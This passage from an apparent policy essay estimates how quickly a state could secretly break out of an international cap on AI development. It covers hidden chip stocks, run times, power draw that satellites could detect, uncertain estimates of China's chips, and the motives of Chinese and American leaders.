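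The remaining 1 percent would still be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, if China's 2 million are a tenth of the world's total. A state that secretly held all of them could do a run of 10^26 operations in about 17 days and one of 10^27 in about six months. At Horinger's rate of power use, they would draw about 420 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal from satellites if the chips were in one place. Epoch estimates Horinger's size partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Spreading the chips out would make them harder to find but slower to use.

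Outsiders also disagree about how many chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington should require cloud companies to identify their customers because estimates vary so widely, and its author hopes the government has better secret figures. An inspector who doesn't know whether China has 290,000 smuggled chips or 1.6 million can't tell whether it is hiding 100,000 of them.

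An AI breakout is probably easier to start in secret in China than in the United States. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on pacing AI development, according to the Institute for Progress. A secret American project would have to recruit from the same workforce, and Chinese researchers would take a much greater risk by speaking out. Democracies can also keep secrets, though. The United States hid the Manhattan Project, and Anthropic kept Mythos inside the company for months.

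### Leaders who may not want to break out

The formula gives the speed of a breakout once a government has decided on one, and Chinese leaders may not want one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in written testimony to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build human-level AI (Chan 2026). *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly argues that the United States and China are competing in different areas and may each lead in some of them. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories loses little under a cap that leaves existing models in use.

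The pressure to build more powerful systems is easier to see in the United States, where private companies are pursuing them openly. Some of their executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have said they now support a slower pace, according to the Institute for Progress. Many American voters also dislike data centers, so an elected government might lose support if it restarted the race.

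Motives can change quickly when a rival seems about to break an agreement, and an authoritarian leader can change policy without warning the public. But present motives still affect *D*, because a government that has never planned for a superintelligence project would have to find the people, choose a design and link its data centers after deciding to start one. China has been building power stations and data centers for other reasons, which would shorten part of that work, but it hasn't yet gathered its best chips in one place.
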